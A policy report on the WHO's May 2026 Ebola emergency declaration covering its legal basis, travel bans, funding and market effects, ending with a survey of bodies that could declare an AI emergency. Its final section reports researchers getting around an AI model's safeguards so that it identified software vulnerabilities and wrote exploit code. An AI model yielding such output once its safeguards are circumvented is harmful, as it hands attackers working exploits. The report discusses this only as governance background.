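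Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Kampala had two confirmed cases. In his WHO statement of 17 May, Tedros acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people were infected and how far the virus had spread. Investigators also knew little about how the cases were connected.

Tedros treated these gaps as a reason for alarm, as the Zika committee had in 2016. Several signs besides the high share of positive samples suggested a large hidden outbreak. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which would be surprising if only a handful of people in Ituri were infected. Several districts also had clusters of unexplained deaths. Armed conflict, travel to and from the mines, and many informal clinics made further spread more likely. Because the virus also had no approved vaccine or treatment, he concluded that the event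 was extraordinary.

Tedros gave the other two tests much less space. On international spread, beyond the Kampala cases, he said only that the DRC's other neighbours were at high risk. He argued the need for coordination in a single sentence. The Ebola committee of June 2019 had made the coordination test the hardest to pass by asking whether temporary recommendations would improve the response, a question Tedros did not raise.

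Case counts soon supported his inference about the size of the outbreak. By 21 May the DRC had 83 confirmed and 746 suspected cases. Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine told the Science Media Centre that the number of suspected cases reported before confirmation suggested the virus had already been spreading.

A hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *Hondius* that month shows why the decision to declare an emergency did not depend on case numbers alone. By 19 May it had caused three deaths and eleven reported cases, about as many as the laboratory-confirmed Ebola cases when Tedros declared the emergency. But health authorities knew who had been on the ship and could monitor them all, while nobody knew how many people in Ituri had been exposed to Ebola.

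### The case that disappeared

The first version of the statement wrongly listed a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, in a person who had returned from Ituri. The DRC's national biomedical research institute then repeated the test and got a negative result. The WHO removed the case from the statement the same day and added a note explaining the change.

The argument for an emergency was just as strong without the false positive, because the international spread was to Uganda and the evidence of a large hidden outbreak came from Ituri. The mistake could still have mattered, because a case in the capital would have meant that the virus had crossed the country. Consulting the committee first would not necessarily have prevented it, because a committee meeting early on 17 May would have seen the same test result. Waiting a few more hours would have prevented it, as would a rule against announcing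 a case in a new city based on one test.

The correction was better than what the WHO did in 2009, when it changed its web page's description of pandemics without notice. Anyone who announces emergencies quickly will sometimes get facts wrong, and visible corrections make it easier to trust the rest.

### Why Tedros did not wait

Tedros told the World Health Assembly that he "did not do this lightly" (*WHO Director General update on Ebola in DRC and Uganda*, 2026). His reasons were that Article 12 allowed it, that he had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, and that he was deeply concerned about the scale and speed of the epidemic. At a press briefing the next day, he added that he had wanted to prevent more deaths and mobilise an international response (WHO, 2026).

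The legal argument rests on the second paragraph of Article 12, under which the committee only has to consider whether there is an emergency if the Director-General and the affected states do not agree. Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cologne, reads the article this way in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) and adds that the decision is not unilateral, because the Director-General must consult the affected state. Khabook sees the speed of the declaration and its basis in the amended rules as evidence that the WHO had learned from COVID-19.

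The fourth paragraph of Article 12 complicates this reading, because it lists the committee's advice among the five things the Director-General must consider. In his statement Tedros cited the other factors except the Annex 2 questionnaire, and he could not have cited advice that did not yet exist. The more natural interpretation is that he must consider the committee's advice on the emergency when the procedure calls for it. A stricter reading, under which he had to obtain the advice first, would make the article's second paragraph nearly pointless, since the committee would have to advise on the emergency whether or not the states agreed.

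This route depends on the cooperation of the affected governments. Tedros thanked both for their frankness about the risk to other countries. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak could not have stopped the declaration, but it could have delayed it a few days by withholding its agreement, which would have forced him to use the slower procedure.

### What the committee's check is worth

The committee agreed on 19 May that there was an emergency. This agreement is weaker evidence than advice given before the declaration would have been, because members who disagreed would have had to contradict a public announcement. However, there is little reason to suspect that they agreed out of politeness. By that day the DRC had 30 confirmed cases and more than 500 suspected ones, so the grounds for declaring an emergency were stronger than on the Sunday.

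Whether the Director-General should declare an emergency before the committee meets depends on how likely the committee is to change the decision. In the earlier decision model, suppose that a timely alarm averts 100 units of harm, a two-day delay reduces that benefit by 1 unit, and a false alarm does 15 units of harm. If there is a 1% chance that the alarm is false and that the committee would stop it, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.15 units, less than the 1 unit lost to the delay, so the Director-General should act first. If the chance is 20%, the expected benefit is 3 units and it is better to wait.

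Bundibugyo Ebola was close to the first case, because laboratories had confirmed a deadly virus in two countries and both governments agreed that an alarm was needed. Mpox in July 2022 was closer to the second, since nobody doubted the virus but the experts disagreed about whether a declaration would help. A Director-General could reasonably declare an emergency before the committee met for Ebola, but wait for its advice on mpox. The danger is that Directors-General will get used to acting first and do so in hard cases too, where the committee's objections are most useful.

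The committee still had work to do. On 17 May Tedros could offer only "WHO advice", and governments had to wait five more days for formal temporary recommendations. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) gives much more detail on laboratories, care for survivors and border checks than the earlier advice did. It warns, for instance, that GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine, cannot detect this virus, and asks for an urgent comparison of the test used in the field with others. In a fast outbreak, it is sensible for one official to decide whether to declare an emergency and for specialists to work out how to respond.

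Liu, a member of the Independent Panel who had worked in earlier Ebola outbreaks, called the decision not to wait "real progress". The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) said the decision "underscored the gravity of the moment". Neither argued that saving two days had changed the course of the epidemic.

### The first decision on the higher level

At the same time, Tedros had to decide whether the event was a pandemic emergency. He announced that it did not meet the criteria but gave no separate reasons, and the WHO's summary of the committee's advice contains none either.

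The likely reason is that the virus was not spreading widely within several countries. On 17 May it was spreading within the DRC, and Uganda had only two imported cases. People catch Ebola through direct contact with the bodily fluids of patients or the dead, and patients are usually not infectious before they have symptoms. Ebola is therefore much less likely than influenza to spread through many countries at once. The WHO rated the global risk as low.

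But the decision was less obvious than this suggests. A high risk of wide spread is enough to meet the first criterion, and Tedros had said the DRC's neighbours were at high risk. Health facilities in Ituri were already struggling. The outcome therefore depended on how many countries had to be at risk, and of how much spread within them, which the Regulations do not specify. An explanation of the decision would have given governments a first precedent for interpreting the new definition.

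In August, after the epidemic had grown enormously, Tedros followed the committee's advice and again found that the event was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). This suggests that a very large epidemic in one country does not qualify as a pandemic emergency. Kenya and Nigeria later reported cases, but by 20 November neither had reported a new one for two weeks, and both were waiting out the 42 days needed to declare their outbreaks over.

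### Restrictions against the advice

In his statement of 17 May, Tedros advised every country not to close its borders or restrict travel and trade, and repeated the 2019 warning that such measures drive people to unmonitored crossings. But he wanted to stop patients and their contacts from travelling, and he asked the DRC and Uganda to screen departing travellers. The temporary recommendations of 22 May were worded more cautiously, and did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time". They also called for states to report any measures affecting international traffic.

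Several governments imposed restrictions anyway:

| Government | Measure |
|---|---|
| United States, May | Barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality |
| Canada | Suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days |
| Qatar | Restricted travel from Uganda and stopped issuing some visas; lifted in November |
| United States, by November | Barred anyone who had been in the DRC in the past 21 days from US-bound flights |

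Khabook is the source for the first two measures. Canada explicitly linked its decision to the FIFA World Cup, and Liu complained that governments were closing borders because of domestic pressure to keep Ebola out of the tournament. South Sudan was on both lists, although on 22 May the WHO recorded the virus only in the DRC and Uganda.

The United States also negotiated a quarantine facility for Americans on a Kenyan military base, to be run without Kenyan health officials, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan. Khabook notes that Article 43, on additional health measures, does not clearly cover a state that puts such a facility in another country.

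Khabook accepts that states may go beyond the WHO's advice but doubts that blanket bans meet the requirement to choose the least restrictive effective measure. The argument is strongest against bans based on nationality. An American surgeon, infected while working in the DRC and taken to Germany for treatment, was among the first people known to have carried the virus out of Africa. A ban on Congolese citizens would have applied to one who had spent the whole year in Paris but not to the surgeon.

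The later American rule is easier to defend because it targets possible exposure. The Rio Times' *Anyone Who Was in Congo Can't Fly to the US* (2026) reports that it covers Americans too, and 21 days is the longest usual time between infection and symptoms. But the rule treats someone who passed briefly through Kinshasa like someone who nursed patients in Ituri, and monitoring travellers after arrival would restrict them less. In May the WHO had considered entry screening outside the region unnecessary, but by November, according to Xinhua, it was recommending targeted measures to identify travellers who might have been exposed.

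The restrictions on Uganda are the hardest to justify. On 8 June Tedros visited an isolation centre in Kampala and told journalists that the restrictions were unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly. He argued in allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) that they harmed the economy and did little against the disease. Qatar did not lift its restrictions until late November, more than four months after the last case the committee recorded in Uganda. Africa CDC congratulated Uganda's foreign ministry on its "sustained engagement" with Qatar, in a statement carried in allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026). Uganda apparently needed diplomacy as well as control of the outbreak to get the restrictions lifted.

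### The epidemic after the declaration

In the DRC the outbreak soon became far larger than the North Kivu epidemic of 2018–2020. The WHO's counts of laboratory-confirmed cases there were:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

These figures are only a rough measure of how fast the virus was spreading, because the early ones were limited by how few people laboratories could test. But they suggest the epidemic had stopped accelerating by the autumn. The DRC reported an average of 68 new cases a day between 7 September and 17 November, and 62 a day over the next fifteen days. Transmission was steady at a very high level, with no sign of ending soon.

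At its second meeting, on 18 August, the committee called the epidemic's growth and geographic spread a matter of "grave concern" (WHO). The recommendations of 24 August gave the DRC more detailed guidance on finding and treating patients, and added a section on social measures, mass gatherings and travel within the country (WHO). Before the third meeting, on 17 November, WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces. Tedros kept the emergency in place the next day. The new recommendations called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, better security for health workers, and less delay between first symptoms and care.

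The follow-up of patients' contacts had improved a great deal. Health workers were following up only 21% of known contacts in May, but reached between 79% and 84% in the eight weeks to early December. This was still below the 95% target, and the percentages exclude contacts whom nobody had identified. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, often among young children (WHO). Patients who die at home may have been infecting relatives for days, and their burials can infect more people.

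Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) reported on 30 November that violence was slowing the response. On 7 December Tedros warned that insecurity could make the outbreak "nearly impossible" to contain, according to ABC News' *DRC Ebola outbreak at risk of becoming 'nearly impossible' to contain* (2026).

### Why Uganda succeeded

Uganda had two confirmed cases when Tedros declared the emergency. The number rose to five in late May (UN Geneva, 2026), including a health worker and a driver, and to seven by 28 May. In August, the committee reported that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July and commended the government for controlling transmission quickly.

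The declaration and much of the advice were the same for both countries, so they cannot explain the difference. Uganda began with a few cases and could trace the people around them. By 18 May its health workers had identified 127 contacts, using software they knew from earlier outbreaks, and the government had opened regional emergency centres. It also postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. In Ituri the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks, armed groups controlled some of the roads, and fighting had recently displaced more than 100,000 people. Five days after the declaration, a treatment centre burned down and dozens of patients fled.

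An earlier declaration could not have produced a vaccine either. The two previous outbreaks of Bundibugyo Ebola had caused only 206 known cases between them, too few to interest a manufacturer. In late May, Liu expected a vaccine to be ready for human trials in six to nine months. She said that the alarm had been raised faster this time but that the outbreak was still going on.

The quick declaration may still have limited the epidemic by bringing experts and supplies to Ituri sooner or making Uganda's neighbours more watchful. Nobody can measure this effect, because there is no similar outbreak of the same virus in which the Director-General waited. The 2018–2020 epidemic is a poor comparison because health workers then had an effective vaccine. A test that could detect the virus at the hospital in Mongbwalu in April would probably have helped more than two extra days of warning.

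## What declarations do to funding, markets and public fear

Tedros's declaration of May 2026 did not oblige any donor to pay for the Ebola response. Apart from the WHO's own duties, the effect of a declaration depends on how other people react. Researchers have tried to measure those reactions in aid money, share prices and internet searches, but in each case it is hard to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the outbreak. A Director-General declares an emergency because an outbreak looks dangerous, so people usually hear the declaration and the bad news together.

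### Pledges and payments

Donors often announce money long before they transfer it. Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck (2021), in *A systematic examination of international funding flows*, distinguish pledges (announcements of intent) from commitments (firm written obligations) and disbursements (actual transfers).

In 2014 even the commitments came slowly. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* reports that the United States committed $750 million and 3,000 military personnel six weeks after the August declaration over Ebola in West Africa. In those weeks cases rose from about 1,100 to more than 6,500. The declaration may have helped prompt the commitment, but so may the rise in cases. Part of the problem was that the world had neither enough money for outbreaks nor a good way to pay it out, according to *Japan's contribution to making global health architecture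 a top political agenda*.

Quirk and her co-authors searched three financial databases and the published literature for money given in response to Ebola and Zika from 2014 to 2019. The databases showed $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion disbursed for Ebola and $150 million to $180 million for Zika. Totals from the literature were as high as $13.1 billion for Ebola and $1.9 billion for Zika, perhaps because some articles counted the same money twice when a government paid an agency that passed it on. Only one database gave the exact date of each transfer, so these totals cannot show how much arrived before and after each declaration.

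A declaration does not determine how much money follows. Donors gave roughly 14 to 21 times as much for Ebola as for Zika, according to the databases, although Chan had declared emergencies over both. Ebola had killed thousands of people, and Zika usually caused a mild illness. Much of the Zika money also stayed in the donor country. American agencies and jurisdictions received 95% of what the United States gave, according to the literature.

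The Ebola epidemic of 2018–2020 provides a rough baseline for funding before a declaration, because almost a year passed before Tedros declared an emergency. By June 2019 the WHO had received 44% of the money it needed for February to July. Britain pledged up to £50 million two days before the July declaration, so it cannot have been reacting to it. The World Bank announced up to $300 million a week after the declaration and may have been responding to it, but a package of that size was probably already in preparation, and the virus had just reached Goma, which could also have prompted the announcement.

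The mpox emergency of 2024 left a shortfall of about $220 million, which *From PHEIC to PHECs* attributes to declining foreign aid.

### The Ebola money of 2026

The best record of what donors did after a declaration comes from the Bundibugyo outbreak. Africa CDC first appealed for $319 million. APA News' *Africa CDC issues $319m appeal to contain Ebola* (2026) reported that donors had already pledged or committed nearly $500 million, though officials were still verifying the contributions. Verification may have reduced the total, because on 5 June Kaseya put pledges at only $315.8 million, according to CP24's *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak* (2026). The $518 million plan covered June to November (WHO, 2026). Within three weeks, Africa CDC had raised its estimate of the money needed to $1.4 billion, including humanitarian aid, according to Xinhua's *1.4 bln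 USD needed to finance Ebola response* (2026).

The table also uses Africa CDC's figures. Those for 18 June come from allAfrica's *Ebola Death Toll in DRC and Uganda Passes 200* (2026), those for September from Xinhua's *Africa CDC hails 2.9-bln-USD pledge* (2026), and those for October from Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Pledged | Paid out | Confirmed cases |
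|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | $316 million | No figure | 400 |
| 18 June | $910 million | Under $90 million | 894 |
| 25 June | $910 million | 13%, or about $118 million | 1,138 |
| 23 September | $2.9 billion | No figure | 7,773 (DRC only) |
| 22 October | About $3 billion | 35%, or about $1.05 billion | 9,735 |

The emergency was in force on every one of these dates, so it cannot explain why pledges rose when they did. Pledges jumped in June around a high-level meeting led by the African Union and had tripled by late September. Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) credits a meeting of foreign ministers that the United States convened in New York, and puts the American contribution at $886 million. Confirmed cases had also risen almost sevenfold since late June. The declaration might account for part of the first $316 million, but the DRC had announced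 the outbreak two days before Tedros declared the emergency, and some donors would have paid for an Ebola response anyway.

The declaration also did not make it easy for the WHO to raise money for its own work. Reuters' *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported in mid-July that the organisation had received about 40% of its $115 million appeal, slightly less than the 44% of an earlier appeal that it had raised by June 2019 without a declaration. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier appeal was nearing its end and governments have cut foreign aid since then, but it does not support the idea that a declaration reliably gets an appeal fully funded.

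In November, Africa CDC reported that donors had paid out more than $900 million. Non-governmental organisations said they had received only about a third of that, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG NRC demande «une approche plus globale et inclusive» dans la riposte* (2026). De-Joseph Kakisingi, a doctor who heads a national council of aid groups in the DRC, described strikes, underpaid staff and areas without a treatment centre, and asked whether donors had really paid the money. In *Ebola en RDC* (2026), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also warned of a gap between the sums raised and what reached patients.

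The money that did arrive probably helped. Harneis (2026), the senior Ebola coordinator, reported in *DR Congo Ebola Response Making Progress, but More Support Urgently Needed* that the response had added 440 beds to about 900 in a month. Harneis also said that the country's wider humanitarian plan had only 49% of its money. An emergency can also draw funds away from other work. *Indirect Effects of Ebola Virus Disease Epidemics on Health Systems* found that earlier Ebola responses had taken money from less urgent health programmes, although in one case the DRC later spent leftover Ebola money on cholera.

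### Which funds wait for a declaration

Very little of this money legally depends on a declaration. The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which donors fill in advance, can pay for the first days of a response whether or not a PHEIC has been declared. On the day he declared the second mpox emergency, Tedros said the WHO had released $1.45 million from the fund, against an initial need of $15 million. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, approved $220.6 million for the Bundibugyo response after the WHO and Africa CDC had declared emergencies (Africa CDC, 2026), but its board decides on each grant.

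*From PHEIC to PHECs* proposes making emergency funding more automatic in Africa. Once Africa CDC declared a continental emergency and the African Union's champion on pandemics endorsed it, institutions such as the African Development Bank would be able to release money immediately. The African Epidemics Fund currently relies on voluntary contributions.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met conditions written into the contract. The money would then go to poor countries. The payout depended on the number of deaths, spread to a second country and the growth of the outbreak, and did not require a PHEIC declaration.

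For Ebola, the contract required at least 250 deaths, and at least 20 in a second country, before the bonds would pay. The epidemic of 2018–2020 killed more than 2,200 people in the DRC but only a handful in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing, before or after Tedros declared an emergency. The scheme paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, more than two months after the COVID-19 declaration, because the contract ruled out payment in the first twelve weeks of an outbreak.

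Investors had reason to want such conditions, because they could estimate the chance of 20 deaths in a second country but not the chance that one official would declare an emergency. Keeping payouts separate from declarations also protects the Director-General from the kind of suspicion that the vaccine contracts caused in 2009. But a trigger based on deaths releases money only after people have died, and may miss a disaster that stays within one country. The designers of a fund for AI emergencies would face the same choice, and would also have to find something to count.

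### How an event study works

Share prices react within minutes, so they ought to reveal more about a declaration than aid money, which takes months to arrive. The usual method is the event study. It compares the return on a share around an event with the return one would have expected if nothing had happened. *Winners and losers from Pfizer and Biontech's vaccine announcement* sets out the most common version, in which researchers use earlier trading days to estimate how a share normally moves with the market:

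expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the share's average return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day of a declaration, a drug company with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 has an expected return of −2.4%. If its shares rise by 1% instead, the abnormal return is 3.4 percentage points. The cumulative effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

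The method works well for finding winners and losers within a market, but less well when a declaration frightens all investors, because subtracting the market's return then removes most of the effect. A study of entire national markets needs another benchmark, such as each index's average return in earlier months. Researchers must also assume that nothing else important happened in the same few days, which is seldom true in an outbreak.

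### What share prices did

*This time is indeed different* (2020), the study most directly about declarations, examined 26 stock market indices around all six PHEIC announcements from 2009 to 2020 and found no consistent pattern. Six events are few, but if a declaration by itself were bad news for the economy, markets would probably have fallen fairly regularly.

Drug companies seem to be an exception to this mixed picture. In *Dangerous infectious diseases*, Donadelli, Kizys and Riedel followed 102 drug-company shares traded in the United States and identified 146 days of disease news between March 2003 and December 2014. The shares tended to rise after such news, and those of small companies rose more, although large companies are more likely to develop a vaccine. The researchers concluded that enthusiasm was driving the trade rather than a sober estimate of profits. They also found that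 general fear in the market, measured with an index of expected volatility, pushed drug shares down. A study cited in *The COVID-19 Outbreak and Affected Countries Stock Markets Response* found that biotechnology shares in Taiwan showed significant abnormal returns during outbreaks.

However, most of the 146 days that Donadelli and his co-authors studied involved other kinds of news, such as vaccine approvals, government orders, research grants and the first cases in new countries. Chan made only three declarations in the whole period. Their argument that the news should not have moved a rational investor is also doubtful for 2009, when the WHO's move to phase 6 activated vaccine contracts. But they cite an example of how publicity alone can move a price. Shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed rose more when the popular press covered a cancer breakthrough than when *Nature* had first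 published it five months earlier. A declaration could also move prices even if it contained no new information for investors.

The largest falls came after the WHO called COVID-19 a "pandemic" on 11 March 2020, a term with no legal effect. *The link Between Stock Exchange Sectors and Indices* found that Romanian indices lost between 3.36% and 5.09% that day. The index that fell most covers energy companies, and oil prices had collapsed two days earlier. Romanian shares had already been falling for ten trading days, and they dipped again once the country went into lockdown.

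Researchers disagree about which date to use when measuring COVID-19's effect on stock prices. *Effect of the Universal Health Coverage Healthcare System on Stock Returns* reports that some used the date of each country's first confirmed case because they thought a single worldwide date could not capture the effect. Another study found that prices fell sharply after the 11 March announcement compared with the 30 days before and after the first local case. This is some evidence that the announcement, or something else that happened worldwide that week, mattered more than the virus's arrival in a country.

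The formal declaration of 30 January had no such obvious effect. Early in the outbreak, shares in American companies with close ties to China did worse than others, while the market held fairly steady. The market began to fall only in the last week of February, almost a month after the declaration, and investors then worried most about companies with heavy debts and little cash.

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of declarations from that of outbreak news in these daily figures. Minute-by-minute prices would help, because the number of infections hardly changes in the hour before and after a press conference. The best cases to study would be meetings whose outcome investors could not guess, such as the January 2020 and July 2022 meetings at which the committee split.

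### Searches and news coverage

A declaration attracts attention for a few days. Donadelli and his co-authors found that news coverage increased on the day of an announcement, peaked on the third day and stayed above average for up to six days. Their average covers only four diseases, including SARS, which predates the power to declare a PHEIC. In two of the four cases, other important news about the disease came out within those six days.

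Husain, Briggs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* that measures other than drugs and vaccines need the public's interest to succeed. Many researchers measure that interest with Google Trends, a free tool that shows how often people search for a term relative to the busiest point in the chosen period. Searches for "coronavirus" rose sharply around 20 January 2020, when China announced that the virus was contagious, in all eight countries covered by *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19*. In a study of six English-speaking countries, cited in *Trends of Online Search of COVID-19 Related Terms in Cyprus*, interest peaked later, on 31 January, the day after the WHO declared an emergency.

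In the second result, interest peaked on the same day in six countries, which suggests a common cause. The declaration may not have been that cause, because on the same day, 31 January, Britain confirmed its first cases and the United States announced restrictions on travellers from China. The data ended in late February, so they cannot show how that peak compares with interest in March. Interest had already risen around 20 January, before the declaration, so the public did not need one to notice the virus.

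It is also unclear what people do after searching. Hu, Lou and colleagues (2020), in *More effective strategies are required to strengthen public awareness of COVID-19*, treat searches as a sign of both attention and willingness to take precautions. Reading them as attention is reasonable, but reading them as willingness to take precautions is doubtful, because someone who looks up a virus may only be curious.

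### Fear and stigma

Surveys measure fear more directly, and those on SARS in 2003 suggest that local conditions influence it more than a global alarm does, because fear varied widely among people who had heard the same news from the WHO. Donadelli and his co-authors cite one survey in which 69% of people in Ontario, where the Canadian outbreak was concentrated, were concerned about catching the disease, compared with 57% in the rest of Canada and 32% in the United States. In Singapore, which also had a serious outbreak, only 14% saw SARS as a personal risk, which the researchers attribute to the authorities' informative communication. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

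Fear of SARS also caused large economic losses without an emergency declaration. People stopped travelling and avoided public places, which hurt tourism and shops. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $30 billion to $100 billion. Anyone who blames a declaration for such losses has to show that they would have been smaller without it.

Stigma is harder to measure, because people who fear it may avoid the clinics and surveys that would record it. Opponents of the 2022 mpox declaration thought it might worsen discrimination against men who have sex with men. The WHO replaced the name "monkeypox" that November after reports of racist and stigmatising language, but scientists had already called for a new name in June, more than a month before Tedros declared an emergency. The declaration therefore cannot have started the stigma, but whether it made the stigma worse is uncertain. Falling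 case numbers after July do not settle the question, since a declaration that scared patients away from testing would also have reduced reported cases.

### Do repeated declarations lose force?

People may stop listening to an alarm they hear too often. The WHO has declared nine emergencies since 2009, four of them since the start of 2020. Some of the evidence fits this idea. Most governments did little after the declaration of January 2020. Countries controlled the first mpox outbreak largely without outside money, and the response to the second had a large funding shortfall. *Building systems for preparedness*, a review of research on public health agencies, describes donors giving more during emergencies and less once the acute phase has passed.

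None of this shows that repetition was the cause. The response to the 2014 Ebola declaration, only the third, was also slow. Falling aid budgets can explain a shortfall in 2024 even if interest in declarations had not declined. Preparedness funding also does not clearly rise and fall with each declaration. *Follow the money* found that donors disbursed more than $165 billion for preparedness between 2016 and 2022, at a fairly consistent rate apart from a surge for vaccination during COVID-19. But it defines preparedness very broadly, so it could miss cuts to the laboratories and surveillance that matter most in an outbreak.

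The Ebola pledges of 2026 are the best evidence against fatigue. Within five weeks of the ninth declaration, when there were fewer than 900 confirmed cases, donors had pledged $910 million. In 2014 the United States took six weeks to commit $750 million, and by then there were more than 6,500 cases. A pledge is easier to make than a commitment, and memories of West Africa may have made donors quicker. Still, donors had clearly not become indifferent to an Ebola declaration, even while aid was being cut.

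False alarms and alarms that never end cause different kinds of fatigue. The WHO's record offers little evidence about fatigue from false alarms, because all nine of its declarations concerned real outbreaks. The closest to a false alarm was swine flu, which turned out milder than many had feared, and the WHO did not make another declaration until five years later. The polio emergency has been in force since 2014, and another three-month extension is unlikely to alarm anyone.

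Affected countries may also grow tired of declarations, because they can lose flights within days but have to wait months for money. A month after the May 2026 declaration, donors had paid less than a tenth of their pledges, while the DRC and Uganda already faced travel bans. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement issued in response to the declaration by IPPS, an international secretariat that promotes faster development of vaccines, tests and treatments, argued that funding should stop arriving only in response to outbreaks.

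## Who could declare an AI emergency today, and what has been proposed

In May 2026 the WHO and Africa CDC each used their power to declare an Ebola emergency. No international organisation has a comparable power over AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments have not even designated a body to coordinate the response to an AI incident. Several organisations could do part of the job, and the United States has shown that one government can take an AI model offline worldwide.

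### What international bodies can do

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They review research on the risks and benefits of AI and advise the UN and governments. The panel could publish alarming findings, but it has no procedure for declaring an emergency based on them. It is also a standing body that writes periodic assessments, whereas an Emergency Committee advises on a single event within days.

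The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to Geneva for two days from 6 July 2026 to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). They could agree on rules for emergencies at such a meeting, but could hardly wait for the next one during a crisis.

UN officials can warn the public about AI at any time. On 14 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Two days later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported. Neither official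 had to apply a definition or consult experts first, and their warnings had no formal consequence.

In 2021 Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others after a severe global shock. He later asked the General Assembly for standing authority to activate it, and his examples of shocks included disruptive activity in cyberspace. Governments did not grant this authority. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority. He can still invite governments to a meeting, but he cannot start a joint response.

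The UN Secretary-General's strongest existing power comes from Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring any matter that may threaten international peace and security to the Security Council. The Council can then determine that a threat to the peace exists and order binding measures. It called the West African Ebola outbreak such a threat in September 2014, so it can act on more than wars. But an AI incident could do enormous damage without threatening peace, and any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a decision.

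Outside the UN, several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. The institutes cooperate through an international network that began meeting in 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes their joint tests of models, including AI agents. The report also mentions the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in July 2025, but does not describe it as a body for emergencies.

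| Body | Assess | Convene | Warn | Declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | Through its reports | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | Yes | No formal role | No |
| UN Secretary-General | With advice from others | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN Security Council | With advice from others | Yes | Yes | Only a threat to peace |
| Network of safety institutes | Yes, through joint tests | Its own members | Through published results | No |
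| China's proposed organisation | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No such power proposed |

A body that wanted to declare an emergency would also need to hear about incidents quickly. The IHR give states 24 hours to report a serious event. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares some reporting rules for AI companies. California gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies send these reports to their regulators, and no international office collects them.

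### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

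After the US government learned of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

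The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Access returned on 1 July.

The government had used export-control law rather than an emergency power designed for AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department stretched both by treating use of a model over the internet as an export, although its own published opinions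 of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken a different view of remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The Commerce Department compelled a company to act through an unpublished order, whereas a WHO declaration is public but compels nobody. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. People in many countries lost access to the models, but their governments had no formal say.

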